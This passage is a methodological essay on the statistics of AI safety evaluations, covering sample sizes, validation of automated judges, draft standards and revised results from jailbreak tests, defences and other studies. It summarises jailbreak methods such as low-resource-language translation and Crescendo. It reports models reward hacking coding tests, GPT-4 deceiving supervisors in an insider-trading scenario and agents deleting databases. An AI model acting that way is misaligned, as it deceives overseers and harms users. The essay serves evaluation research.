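Huang and colleagues built a benchmark of 200 harmful requests, selected from 1,823 in six public test sets and mostly reworded. They justified this size with the bootstrap. For sample sizes from 10 to 200, they drew 1,000 random samples of their results and measured the width of the 95% confidence interval for each of ten attacks. With 200 requests, the average width was 6.21 percentage points, or about three points on each side. They concluded that 200 requests give more than 90% power to distinguish two attacks, because the gaps between attacks typically exceed ten points.

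For an ordinary ASR near 50%, an interval from 200 prompts is 13.9 points wide, more than twice as wide as theirs. Much of the difference comes from how they score responses. For each request, they wrote a list of the specific content that a harmful answer would have to include, with 4.3 items on average. A response's score *S* is the share of those items that it contains, and the ASR is the average score. Since *S* is between 0 and 1, *S*² is never larger than *S*, so for an average score of *μ*

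$$\mathrm{Var}(S)=\mathbb{E}[S^2]-\mu^2\;\le\;\mu(1-\mu)$$

The two sides are equal only if every response scores 0 or 1, and partial scores make the variance smaller. Suppose an attack has an ASR of 30% on 200 prompts. If 30% of the responses score 1 and the rest score 0, the interval is 12.7 points wide. If 40% score 0.5, 40% score 0.25 and 20% score 0, the ASR is still 30%, but the interval is only 5.2 points wide.

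Low success rates narrow the intervals further, because the variance falls as the ASR moves from 50% towards zero. The most successful attack reached only about 30% on this benchmark, averaged over the tested models. An interval of 6.21 points implies a standard deviation of about 22 points between prompts. With all-or-nothing scoring, the standard deviation would be that small only for an ASR of about 5% (or 95%). It is also unclear from the description of the bootstrap whether each prompt's score was first averaged over the five tested models, which would have further reduced the variation between prompts.

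Researchers who count each response as a success or a failure therefore can't rely on this analysis. With 200 prompts per attack and attack success rates of 30% and 20%, an ordinary unpaired comparison has 64% power. Reaching 90% power takes about 390 prompts per attack.

Huang and colleagues also argue that 200 is enough because the interval narrows much more slowly beyond 100 prompts. But this slowdown occurs with any data because the interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Doubling the sample always narrows the interval by 29%, whether from 100 to 200 prompts or from 200 to 400. The slowdown alone therefore can't justify a particular sample size, which also depends on how much precision the claim requires.

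The case for 200 prompts is stronger for the overall ranking of attacks than for the paper's results by topic. Seven of the benchmark's 20 topics have only four requests each. With a standard deviation of 22 points, an interval from four requests would be roughly 44 points wide.

### Human labels for checking a judge

Failure-First, a project that tests AI systems against adversarial attacks, sets a minimum sample size for checking its judges rather than for the test set. An audit of one judge, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, found that only three of 20 verdicts were correct. The project now requires every judge to be checked on at least 20 responses with known labels and rejects any judge with accuracy below 70%.

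A judge that gets 14 of the 20 right just passes. The Wilson interval for its true accuracy runs from 48.1% to 85.5%, so the judge could be nearly useless or fairly good. A judge with a true accuracy of 60% would pass about a quarter of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 80% would fail about 9% of the time.

The rule is much better at detecting very bad judges. For three correct verdicts out of 20, the interval is 5% to 36%, far below 70%, so the audit was more than enough to reject the judge. Failure-First also called that judge worse than random guessing, which would be right 20% of the time with five categories. The audit doesn't establish this, because the interval includes 20%.

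Overall accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. If 14 of the 20 labelled responses are refusals, a judge that labels everything a refusal passes with 70% accuracy, although it never detects a harmful response. Another of the project's judges was about 70% accurate on 20 responses but wrongly flagged 12 of 39 responses to harmless requests.

A longer proposal from Failure-First tries to deal with both problems. It sets three levels, depending on how people will use the results:

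- For internal research and academic papers, at least 30 labelled responses and 50% accuracy.
- For published rankings and marketing, at least 50 labelled responses and 70% accuracy.
- For regulation and insurance, at least 100 labelled responses and 85% accuracy.

The sample must include every type of verdict, and evaluators must report the judge's errors separately for each type. At least two people label each response. The highest level requires three, so 100 responses need 300 human labels.

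The proposal also sets minimum values of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60 for Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the agreement goes beyond chance. If *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed share of agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected by chance,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The judge that calls everything a refusal has a kappa of zero, so it would fail at every level. The kappa requirement is especially important at the lowest level, because random guessing also achieves 50% accuracy when two categories are equally common. In that case, a kappa of 0.20 raises the required accuracy to 60%.

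The larger samples narrow the intervals only moderately. A judge that just reaches the required accuracy would have an interval of 56% to 81% at the middle level and 77% to 91% at the highest. Failure-First chose 70% because its best small judge achieved about that, and it says none of its judges reaches 85%. The thresholds therefore reflect what its tools could do, and the proposal does not calculate how much error in an ASR they would allow. The project's own rule of 20 labelled responses would not meet even the lowest level.

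Other research suggests that no single number of labels fits every study. People often disagree about a response, so a team with a fixed budget has to choose between labelling more responses and collecting more labels for each. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary* (2024) uses simulation to study how this trade-off affects false findings and statistical power when researchers compare two models.

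### A draft standard for AI that controls machines

Failure-First has also written a draft voluntary standard, F1-STD-001, for AI systems that control robots and other machines. According to the project's summary of version 0.2, evaluators should test at least 15 families of attack, with at least 20 scenarios for each. They should score the system's words and actions separately, because half of the project's test records contained both a safety disclaimer and a harmful action.

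The draft also requires at least two judges from different providers for results meant for regulators or the public, and evaluators must disclose how accurate each judge is. The project had found two judges that produced the same attack success rate, 72.4%, but agreed on only 32% of individual verdicts. Success rates need 95% confidence intervals, and at least a fifth of the scenarios in each round must be new, in case the model's developer trained it on the old ones.

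Twenty scenarios give only a rough estimate for one family of attack. If ten attacks succeed, the confidence interval for the success rate is 30% to 70%, and if none succeed, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. The 15 families together make 300 scenarios. If all 300 were independent and none produced harm, the upper bound on the average harm rate would be about 1%. But scenarios within a family probably resemble each other. With a correlation of only 0.1 within families, the 300 scenarios would provide about as much information as 103 independent ones, and the bound would be nearly 3%.

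Some of the project's own results come from smaller samples. Failure-First's *Six New Attack Families* reports preliminary success rates of 67%, 63% and 56% for three families, based on six, eight and nine tests respectively. The intervals are 54 to 60 percentage points wide, and the project states that these numbers do not distinguish the three families from one another.

The table lists the proposed minimums. None can substitute for another, because a test can meet a minimum for attempts and still have too few prompts or an unreliable judge.

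| Proposal | Minimum | Claim it is meant to support | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen, single number | 3 attempts per prompt | How the model usually responds to a given prompt | 95% agreement with the majority of 20 responses from one model | Recommendation in the paper's conclusion |
| Larsen, by temperature | 1 attempt at zero, 3 at 0.3, more at higher temperatures, 10 across several temperatures | The same, with a stricter target | More than 97% agreement, for the same model | Recommendation in the October 2026 abstract |
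| Huang and colleagues | 200 prompts | Which of two attacks works better, if they differ by at least ten points | Bootstrap of partial scores | Size of their own benchmark |
| Failure-First, working rule | 20 labelled responses, 70% accuracy | That a judge is fit for use | Failure of one of its judges | Internal rule |
| Failure-First, three levels | 30, 50 or 100 labelled responses; 50%, 70% or 85% accuracy | That a judge is fit for research, rankings or regulation | Accuracy of its own judges and conventional values of kappa | Proposal |
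| F1-STD-001 | 20 scenarios for each of 15 attack families | That an AI system controlling a machine withstands attacks | The project's tests of 201 models | Voluntary draft, adopted by no standards body |

### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed official advice is the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It sets no minimum number of test items. It advises evaluators to choose the number with a power analysis "where possible", run several trials per item within their budget, and report standard errors or intervals. It also advises them to compare an automatic judge with human judgements on a representative sample, but does not specify the sample's size.

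This comes close to requiring evaluators to justify their sample size, but "where possible" makes the requirement easy to avoid. The guidance also excludes attempts to get past a model's safeguards (including automated tests of refusals), tests of AI agents, and studies of how much AI helps people carry out a task. Most evaluations that report an ASR are therefore outside its scope, although its statistical advice would apply to them equally well.

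The guidance does give numbers for dividing a test set. Evaluators who adjust their prompts or settings to get the best performance from a model should use different items for the final result. As a starting point, the Network suggests two to five items for first experiments, 70% to 80% for adjustment and 20% to 30% for the final test. If a team divided HarmBench's 400 prompts this way, only 80 to 120 would remain for the published result, with a margin of error of 9 to 11 points for an ASR near 50%. The division protects against bias but makes the result less precise. The Network notes in a footnote that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of items usually matters more.

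The same guidance describes Appendix 3 of the Safety and Security chapter in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. The appendix requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it is sound for the conditions of the test, and externally valid if it carries over to real conditions. A very small sample could make a result hard to reproduce, but a developer cannot tell from these three requirements whether 50 prompts are too few.

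In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026, with comments due by the end of March. Its practices are voluntary, so a minimum sample size would not be binding even if the final version included one. NIST asked commenters which practices were already established and which were still emerging, which suggests the field is unsettled.

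A second NIST document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), uses a type of regression that estimates how difficult each question is, which can measure uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. If so, the number of questions needed for a given precision depends partly on the method of analysis. NIST's announcement of the document says there is "no one-size-fits-all formula" for measuring performance, and leaves the choice of method to the evaluator.

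NIST is also working on tests with human participants. In November 2026 it published a draft on measuring uplift, the improvement in people's performance when they have help from AI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February 2027. (SI stands for superintelligence.)

Government evaluators report uncertainty in at least some of their work. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested how well the Chinese model Kimi K3 could exploit software vulnerabilities. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows the results with 95% confidence intervals, which let readers see how precise each result is even without a rule about sample size.

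### Should there be a fixed minimum?

The main advantage of a fixed minimum is that anyone, including a reviewer or journalist who knows no statistics, can check it by counting the prompts. Checking a power analysis is harder, because the result depends on the size of the difference the team says it wants to detect. A team that can run only 50 prompts per model can say it is looking for a gap of 28 points, and 50 will be enough by that calculation. The reviewer then has to argue about whether smaller gaps matter.

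A minimum sample size would also prevent the worst cases, and for many tests it would add little work or expense. Monteuuis and colleagues drew conclusions about published ASRs in general from an evaluation set of ten prompts. Cisco tested 50 HarmBench prompts when it could have afforded all 400. The judge that was right on three of 20 responses produced results in the expected format, and no automatic check had detected the problem. Labelling 20 responses by hand, which takes perhaps an hour or two, was enough to reveal the error.

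The objection to a single minimum is that the right sample size depends on the claim. One verified harmful response shows that a model can produce it, and requiring at least 200 prompts would add nothing. But 200 prompts with no harmful responses only put an upper bound of 1.5% on the harm rate, and showing that a model's harm rate fell from 1% to 0.5% takes several thousand prompts per model. A single threshold would be too strict for the first claim and far too lenient for the last. Readers might also assume that any sample that meets the minimum is adequate, which could make weak results look stronger than before.

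*Sample Size Justification*, a chapter of Daniël Lakens's textbook *Improving Your Statistical Inferences*, lists six approaches to justifying a sample size: measuring almost the whole population, using all available resources, planning for a given power, planning for a given precision, following a rule of thumb, and offering no justification. A fixed minimum is a rule of thumb, and it can be reasonable if someone has worked out which claims it supports. But a team that adopted Huang and colleagues' 200 prompts and used a judge with all-or-nothing verdicts would get much less precision than Huang and colleagues did.

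Evaluators can also meet a minimum without learning much more. The easiest way to get from ten prompts to 100 is to write ten versions of each, which adds far less information than 90 unrelated prompts would. A minimum that counts only unrelated scenarios would prevent this, but it would be harder to check because somebody would have to decide which scenarios are unrelated.

Cost is a more serious obstacle for tests with agents or people. Gray Swan's test of cheating uses 25 scenarios and SudoBench uses 45, and each scenario needs a working environment for the agent. An uplift study must recruit volunteers and may need experts to grade their work. If 40% of people succeed at a task without AI and 50% with it, the study needs 385 people in each group to have 80% power. Requiring samples this large would probably lead to fewer studies instead of larger ones, and a small study with a wide interval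 is more useful than none.

High costs can justify running a small study, but not drawing a strong conclusion from it. A team with 50 volunteers in each group can reliably detect only differences of about 28 points or more, so if it finds no significant effect, it can't conclude that the AI offers little help. It could still publish the result with its interval and the smallest difference it could reliably detect. Both SudoBench and Chen et al. already report this minimum detectable effect, which takes one extra calculation and no additional data.

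A minimum precision would avoid some of the problems of a minimum number. For example, a conference could require a margin of error of at most ten percentage points for any ASR in a paper's abstract. An ASR near 50% would require about 96 independent prompts, or more if the prompts fall into groups of similar ones, because the interval has to account for the similarity. This rule would be almost as easy to check as a minimum number of prompts, provided the interval is correct. It would not account for the judge's bias, and a margin of ten points is too wide to be useful for harms that occur less than 1% of the time.

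The case for a fixed minimum is strongest where testing is cheap and the claim is nearly always the same, as with single-message attacks on public test sets. The simplest rule there would be to run the whole set, as Beyer and colleagues recommend. A fixed minimum also suits checks of a judge, because their purpose is standard and most teams can afford human labels for a few hundred responses. Twenty labels are enough to reject a terrible judge, but the intervals above show that they are too few to approve a good one. For tests of agents and studies with people, it is more realistic to require a stated minimum detectable effect than a fixed number of scenarios or participants.

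## Safety results that changed when they were tested again

Researchers have revised published safety results after collecting more responses, regrading old ones, using stronger attacks on a system or finding a mistake in their calculations. The revised claims need the same checks as the originals, and some are based on no more evidence than the results they replaced.

### Defences that seemed to do nothing

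In March 2026, Failure-First, the small project that drafted the robot standard, tested whether safety instructions in the system prompt protect a model. It ran ten attack scenarios on three models under four conditions and graded the 120 responses (30 per condition) with a keyword rule. The project reported on its blog that simple defences had no effect on "permissive" models, those that already tend to comply. For example, Nemotron 30B's attack success rate (ASR) was 80% both without a defence and with either of the two simpler ones.

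The project then had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, grade the same 120 responses.

| Condition | Successes, keyword rule | Successes, language model |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15 of 30 (50%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| One-line safety instruction | 12 of 30 (40%) | 2 of 30 (7%) |
| Five safety rules | 12 of 30 (40%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Instructions for spotting attacks | 9 of 30 (30%) | 2 of 30 (7%) |

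The keyword rule looked for signs of compliance such as step-by-step formatting and the absence of refusal phrases. Models with a defence often discussed the request at length before declining it. Some refused inside the format the attacker demanded, for example by returning a correctly formatted command whose action was "refuse". The rule counted these responses as successful attacks.

The keyword rule added 17 percentage points to the ASR without a defence and 23 to 37 points with one. Failure-First concludes that keyword rules are biased against defences in particular, because a defended model explains its reasoning more. But much of the difference arises because a defence that works leaves more failed attempts for the rule to flag by mistake. If the rule caught every real success, it wrongly flagged 33 of the 105 failed attempts, or 31%. If that rate had been the same with and without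 a defence, the rule would have added 21 points without one and about 30 with one.

Failure-First also reports that no comparison between two conditions is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But in the pooled counts, the difference between ten successes in 30 and one in 30 has a p-value of 0.006 by Fisher's exact test, which remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for all six pairs of conditions. However, the test treats the 30 responses in each condition as independent, although they come from only ten scenarios, and the post reports no human labels for them. It is plausible that the defences worked on these scenarios, but the evidence is preliminary.

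The correction overstates the defences' effect on Nemotron, the permissive model. After regrading, one of ten attacks succeeded without a defence, one of ten with the one-line instruction and none of ten with the five rules. Failure-First presents this as a defence effect, although the one-line instruction left the number of successes unchanged and the five rules reduced it by one. The data for the five rules are compatible with anything from a 40-point fall in the attack success rate to a 19-point rise.

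The regrading showed that Nemotron was not permissive on these scenarios, so a defence had almost nothing to prevent. Nearly all of the improvement came from the other two models, whose successes fell from nine in 20 to one in 20 with either of the two simpler defences. The original claim would have been weak even if the keyword rule had been right, because eight successes in ten both with and without a defence would have been compatible with a 34-point fall.

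### A harmful side effect that vanished

In the same experiment, a defence seemed to do harm. Under the keyword rule, the instructions for spotting attacks raised the attack success rate for emotional manipulation by 33 percentage points. After regrading, the rate was 0% in every condition. The ten scenarios covered several kinds of attack, so each kind had only a few responses per condition, and the 33-point rise may have come from a single response out of three.

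In a later post, Failure-First describes the side effect as a rise of about ten points, measured on about 40 responses, and says it had been preparing a separate paper on the effect. The keyword rule had wrongly counted hedged but helpful sentences as signs of an active defence. Regrading gave a p-value of 1.0. Failure-First says in the post that it regraded the same responses, but also that the sample was larger, and does not give the new size.

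Failure-First was right to withdraw the claim, since the only evidence for it came from a faulty judge. But defences could still have this side effect. If 40 responses were divided evenly between two conditions and none succeeded, the true ASR with the defence could be as high as 16%, which is consistent with the ten-point rise that the project first reported.

### "No safety improvement" in Gemma 4

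When Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, Failure-First ran its standard set of attacks on the 31-billion-parameter version. The attacks succeeded 60% of the time, the same rate as for Gemma 3, and the project reported "no safety improvement". It then extended the test to 342 responses across ten types of attack and withdrew the statement.

The 60% figure did not change, but tests of other attacks provided new evidence. DeepInception succeeded in 33.3% of attempts on Gemma 4 and 91.7% on Gemma 3 (*p* = 0.0046). Crescendo, an attack spread over several messages, succeeded in 10% of attempts on Gemma 4 and 50% on Gemma 3. Failure-First now says that Google's safety training helped against attacks that escalate step by step, but not against others.

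The first half of the revised claim has reasonable support, although the samples behind it are probably small. Eleven successes out of 12 would give the 91.7% rate. The post calls the Crescendo result significant without giving a p-value or a sample size. A fall from 50% to 10% would be significant with 20 responses per model (*p* ≈ 0.01) but not with 10 (*p* ≈ 0.14).

The second half has much less support. Gemma 4 complied with 88.2% of requests for physical actions by a robot. The post lists this as "no improvement" but gives no Gemma 3 figure for those requests. The same is true of the attack that demands a fixed output format. Only three of the attack types in the post's comparison have results for both models. On the third, the standard set, both models scored 60%, but equal scores on a sample of unknown size do not show that the models are equally safe.

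### A judge that raised one rate and lowered another

The judge that was right in only three of 20 cases had already graded results from Crescendo attacks on DeepSeek-R1 for a paper that Failure-First submitted to CCS, a computer security conference. In the audit, the judge labeled 58% of the responses "partial compliance", including refusals and ordinary answers to harmless questions.

The project reported two attack success rates (ASRs), a strict one that counted only full compliance and a broad one that also counted partial compliance. After regrading, the strict ASR rose from 30% to 65% and the broad ASR fell from 100% to 85%. A judge that grades most responses as partial compliance distorts both rates, because it raises the broad ASR when it misgrades refusals and lowers the strict ASR when it misgrades full compliance.

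The new strict rate is more believable than the old one because a person graded 14 of the 20 responses. Another small language model graded the other six, and the post does not report its accuracy. Failure-First gives an interval of 43% to 82%, which treats the 20 responses as independent, but they came from ten scenarios, each run twice. If the two runs usually agreed, the interval would be closer to 35% to 86%.

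The project called the judge "worse than random". The audit was too small to show that, but a judge that performed no better than random would also have needed replacing.

### Scots Gaelic requests to GPT-4

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used a large sample in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They translated all 520 AdvBench requests into twelve languages and sent them to a date-stamped version of GPT-4 at a temperature of zero. People labelled the responses. The attack success rate was 43% in Scots Gaelic, with an interval of 39% to 47%, and 1% in the original English.

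In *How to evaluate jailbreak methods*, Bowen, Emmons and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Berkeley describe trying to reproduce the result. They sent GPT-4 the original paper's example, a request for dangerous instructions in Scots Gaelic. The response began much like the excerpt in the original paper, which showed only the first few lines, but the rest was so vague that it would have been of little or no use.

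The group's paper, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* by Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), describes the outputs as "generally vacuous or incoherent". It gives no rate to replace the 43%, so the re-test shows that the usual reading of that number was off, but not by how much.

The two teams may not even disagree about the responses. Yong and colleagues counted a success whenever GPT-4 engaged with the request and stayed on topic. They had a separate label for nonsense, which 12% of the Scots Gaelic responses received. A vague answer on the right topic was therefore a success under their rule, and 43% may be an accurate count of such answers. But their abstract says that GPT-4 "provides actionable items" in 79% of cases, which is a stronger claim than the labels support. (The 79% also counts a request as successful if it worked in any of four languages, so each request had four chances.)

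Souly and colleagues have much better evidence about automatic judges. Five people rated 1,361 responses to 17 attacks, and the team compared their median rating with the scores from several judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, a keyword rule scored responses 0.48 higher than people did on average. Its ranking of the attacks correlated at −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to rank higher the attacks that people found less effective. The 43% reported by Yong and colleagues was caused by the definition of success they gave their labellers. The bias in automatic judges cannot explain it, because those labellers were people.

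The Berkeley group also suggests that so many successful attacks produce poor answers because rewording a request to get past a model's safeguards can make it harder for the model to answer well. To separate this effect from refusals, the group applied 37 attacks to harmless multiple-choice questions, which GPT-4o should not refuse. Its accuracy was 75% without an attack and fell under nearly all the attacks, in some cases to below 15%. On Dolphin, a model without safety training, the attacks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to produce the least useful answers.

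Bowen and colleagues report that many attacks with published success rates near 100% scored below 0.2 on their scale. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the correction. Their score gives partial credit for specific and convincing answers, so an average of 0.2 does not mean that 20% of attempts succeeded, and some of the tested models were newer than the attacks.

Grading all 520 original responses for usefulness would complete the case against the Scots Gaelic attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested a similar translation attack, and its success rate ranged from 3% to 96% depending on the judge. Until someone grades the original responses, that range may be the best indication of how much the grading matters.

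### Failures that a stronger attack found

A defence can look good because the testers attacked it badly. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build a system that would never continue a story with someone getting injured. It trained a classifier to recognise such continuations, using about 6,000 examples that contractors had written to fool it, a method called adversarial training. Redwood hoped for extremely high reliability, and its first blog post gave the impression that it had made good progress towards it.

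In a later post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood called the first post's tone "too positive" and said it had added a note to the original. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on randomly sampled stories. After the paper came out, a team member took about 40 minutes to construct a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of describing an injury.

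One verified failure refutes the claim that a system never fails, so the revised account does not depend on a large sample. However, the attacker in the test could write the continuation as well as the start of the story, which makes failures easier to find than in ordinary use. Redwood Research suspects that the earlier gains came partly from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' habits. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline because their instructions rewarded a low injury score rather than an obvious injury.

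Redwood does not claim to have shown that adversarial training fails, because its small models and other training choices could explain the result. For example, the classifier did not even learn to recognise the kind of example it was trained on. At the standard 50% threshold, it labelled more than 99% of the contractors' held-out tool-assisted examples as harmless.

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini has broken more than 30 published defences of machine-learning models. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, he examines a paper, published at a leading security conference, that claimed to protect image classifiers against small changes to the pixels. The paper reported more than 60% accuracy on pictures of handwritten digits when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

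That accuracy is impossible, whatever the sample size. Every pixel lies between 0 and 1, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every picture into the same medium grey square. A classifier can only give all these squares the same answer or answer at random, and with ten digits it will be right about 10% of the time. The paper also reported a higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%), which is another sign of a weak attack.

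Carlini found a bug in the code the authors had used to attack their own defence. After he changed one line, the defence's accuracy fell to 0%. The authors responded with a new component that the paper had not described, and he broke this version with another one-line change. They later sent a third version with about 300 lines of changes, and he broke it by disabling one line.

The authors argued that they had left out the extra components to save space and because they were not fundamental to the method. Carlini replied that if the defence fails without them, the paper should have described them. His negative result is the best supported of the cases here, since the arithmetic rules out the original figure and anyone with the code can repeat the attacks. A repaired defence might still work, but the authors would have to publish one.

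### Two corrections from Anthropic and METR

Companies and evaluators have also changed published figures in corrections that show no outside pressure. In May 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reported on reward hacking, in which a model makes a test pass without doing the task. For one evaluation, Anthropic wrote coding tasks with no honest solution, for example because the test had a bug. It measured how often each model cheated, with and without an instruction not to.

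The card originally gave the cheating rates with the instruction as 5% for Opus 4 and 10% for Sonnet 4. Anthropic corrected them to 19% and 7% in September 2025. In a footnote, the company said it had found an error in the Opus figure but did not describe it. The rates without the instruction changed slightly because the sample was larger.

The correction reverses the order of the two models, but the text under the table still describes the old numbers. According to that text, Opus 4 did best with the instruction and may be easier to steer than Sonnet 4, and the instruction cut Opus 4's cheating more than ninefold. In the corrected figures, the instruction cut cheating from 51% to 19% for Opus 4, a factor of 2.7, and from 51% to 7% for Sonnet 4, a factor of 7.3. Anthropic gives no sample size or margin of error with these rates, although it does for other tests in the same document. Readers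 can't check whether the new order is due to chance.

The evaluation organisation METR corrected a measure of capability, which developers and governments use when they judge how dangerous a model could be. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. The estimate comes from about 230 tasks, with typically eight attempts at each. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* the time horizon, the assumed probability of success is

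$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

where *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that until 3 March 2026, the software did not simply choose the *h* and *β* that fitted the data best. It maximised

$$10\,\ell(h,\beta)-\beta^2$$

where *ℓ* is the weighted log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve fits the results. The second term penalises steep curves, so all the fitted curves were slightly too flat. The strongest models succeed on most of the tasks, including many of the long ones, and a flatter curve through such results takes longer to fall to 50%. This made their time horizons too long. For weak models the error mostly worked in the other direction.

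METR had not run any new tests, but removing the penalty shortened the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the top model at the time, fell from 14.5 hours to 12, according to the forum commenter tdko.

The fix is sound, but the corrected figure remains very uncertain. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, far more than the correction. Other reasonable curves lower the time horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public lowers the figure for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of research-engineering tasks on which it did very well. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.)

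Because of how the curve is fitted, better performance can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR replaced every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Removing the unexpected failures on easy tasks made the best-fitting curve steeper, so it dropped to 50% success at a shorter task length. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices of method.

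### When a failed re-test does not refute the original

Even a large, well-graded re-test can fail to reproduce a correct result. The simplest reason is that the model has changed. Souly and colleagues found that an attack called GCG worked against GPT-3.5 Turbo but not against GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, possibly because developers had trained the newer models to resist it. A low success rate on GPT-4o is therefore not evidence that the original researchers made a mistake. Companies can also update a model or add a filter without changing the model's name, and a re-tester may not notice.

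Publishing a prompt can also change what it measures. A developer may train a model to refuse a widely known request, while slightly different requests still succeed. Someone who repeats the exact test will then no longer see the problem.

In a published insider-trading scenario, GPT-4 under pressure was willing to trade on inside information and deceive its supervisors. A re-test ran the published prompt and 200 rewordings of it 100 times each on several other models. Llama 3 assisted with the insider trading in more than 85% of runs on the published wording, but in about 1% of runs on much shorter versions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every version. Whether a replication on Llama 3 confirmed the original finding could therefore depend on whether it copied the prompt or summarized the scenario.

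The re-testers suspect that the published prompt entered the training data and created a blind spot, but their data do not establish this. Exposure to a known safety test would more likely make a model refuse, and the dataset carried a marker intended to keep it out of training. Rewordings of about the same length also led to more violations. A much shorter prompt almost certainly drops some of the details that put the model under pressure. Prompt length or the missing details could explain the gap just as well as training on the prompt. Whatever the cause, 100 runs of one prompt give a precise measure of the response to that prompt but little evidence about the scenario in general.

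The replication itself may also be faulty. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) built ROGUE-AI, a system that recreates reported incidents in which AI agents caused harm, such as deleting a company's database. Each replication has a control version that removes only the supposed cause. They made 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five current models on them, usually three times per condition. In 51 of the replications, no model caused the reported harm.

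They then examined why. In 23 of the 51, an older or weaker model caused the harm in the unchanged replication, which suggests that current models no longer make those mistakes. Another 16 succeeded after the team repaired the replication, because some had given the agent too few turns to reach the harmful step and others lacked a detail of the real product that the public report had left out. The remaining 12 never succeeded, in most cases because the report did not describe what had led up to the harmful action.

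Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications, although only 53% worked at first. The 89% is best read as the share in which they could find some model and set-up that caused the harm. Failed replications got further chances, which raises the figure much as repeated attempts raise an attack success rate. To limit this problem, they allowed only changes that were consistent with the report and made the same changes to the controls. In five of the repaired replications, GPT-4.1-mini caused harm in at least five of ten runs each, while the controls caused none in 100 runs.

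They conclude that a failed replication does not show a report to be false. Even without the repairs, the sample size supports this, since 15 runs without harm are consistent with a true harm rate of up to about 20%. Before drawing conclusions from a failure, they also ran a model with instructions to behave recklessly, a check that other re-testers could copy. If even a reckless model causes no harm, the replication probably could not have detected the problem. The check raised a warning in 44 of the 51 failed replications, compared with six of the 55 successful replications that had a control.

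ROGUE-AI also tested a sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, but Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 replications. The team excluded these because they weren't evidence that the model itself had behaved safely. A further set-up error left 63 usable replications. The model caused harm in 12% of them, compared with 15% to 35% for the earlier five models.

### What caused the changes

The most common cause among these cases is a bad judge or a poor definition of success. But four of the nine cases come from one project that used weak judges, so the count is not a reliable guide to how common each cause is in the field.

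| Result | What changed | Main cause | Support for the revised claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-First, defences | No effect became a large fall in the ASR | Bad judge | Fair overall, none for the "permissive" model |
| Failure-First, side effect | A rise in the ASR disappeared | Bad judge, with few responses | Good for withdrawing the claim, poor for ruling out harm |
| Failure-First, DeepSeek-R1 | Strict ASR rose from 30% to 65% | Bad judge | Good for the direction, weak for the exact rate |
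| Failure-First, Gemma 4 | No improvement became improvement against two attacks | Too few kinds of prompt | Fair for the two attacks, weak for the rest |
| Yong and colleagues, Scots Gaelic | 43% success became mostly useless answers | Loose definition of success | Plausible, but without a new rate |
| Redwood Research, injury classifier | Apparent progress became clear failures | Weak attack | Strong |
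| Carlini, image classifier | Accuracy under attack fell to 0% | Weak attack, caused by a bug | Very strong |
| Anthropic, reward hacking | Opus 4 went from 5% to 19% | Unexplained error in the figure | Unclear without a sample size |
| METR, time horizon | Opus 4.6 went from 14.5 to 12 hours | Error in the analysis | Strong for the fix, weak for the exact figure |

None of these revisions happened because a model had changed. Model changes do account for 23 of the 51 initial failures in ROGUE-AI, but there they are a reason not to revise the original report.

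Only the Gemma 4 revision resulted from too few prompts, and there the problem was the narrow range of attacks more than the number of responses. Chance may still be a more common cause than these revisions suggest, because three of the Failure-First revisions mainly regraded existing responses. Regrading can expose a bad judge but cannot show how the result would vary with new prompts. Chance is easier to see when researchers collect new responses, as when the gap Chen and colleagues had found between two attacks shrank from seven points to 1.2.

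The order of the checks in a re-test therefore matters. Regrading the original responses comes first, because it takes little work and any change in the result must come from the judge. Running the same prompts again on the same version of the model then shows how much its responses vary, and new prompts show whether the result extends beyond the original set. A team that changes the judge, the prompts and the model all at once may get a very different number without knowing why. Regrading is possible only if the original team kept its responses, and rerunning the prompts is possible only if the old version of the model is still available.

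## How corrections are published and who must publish them

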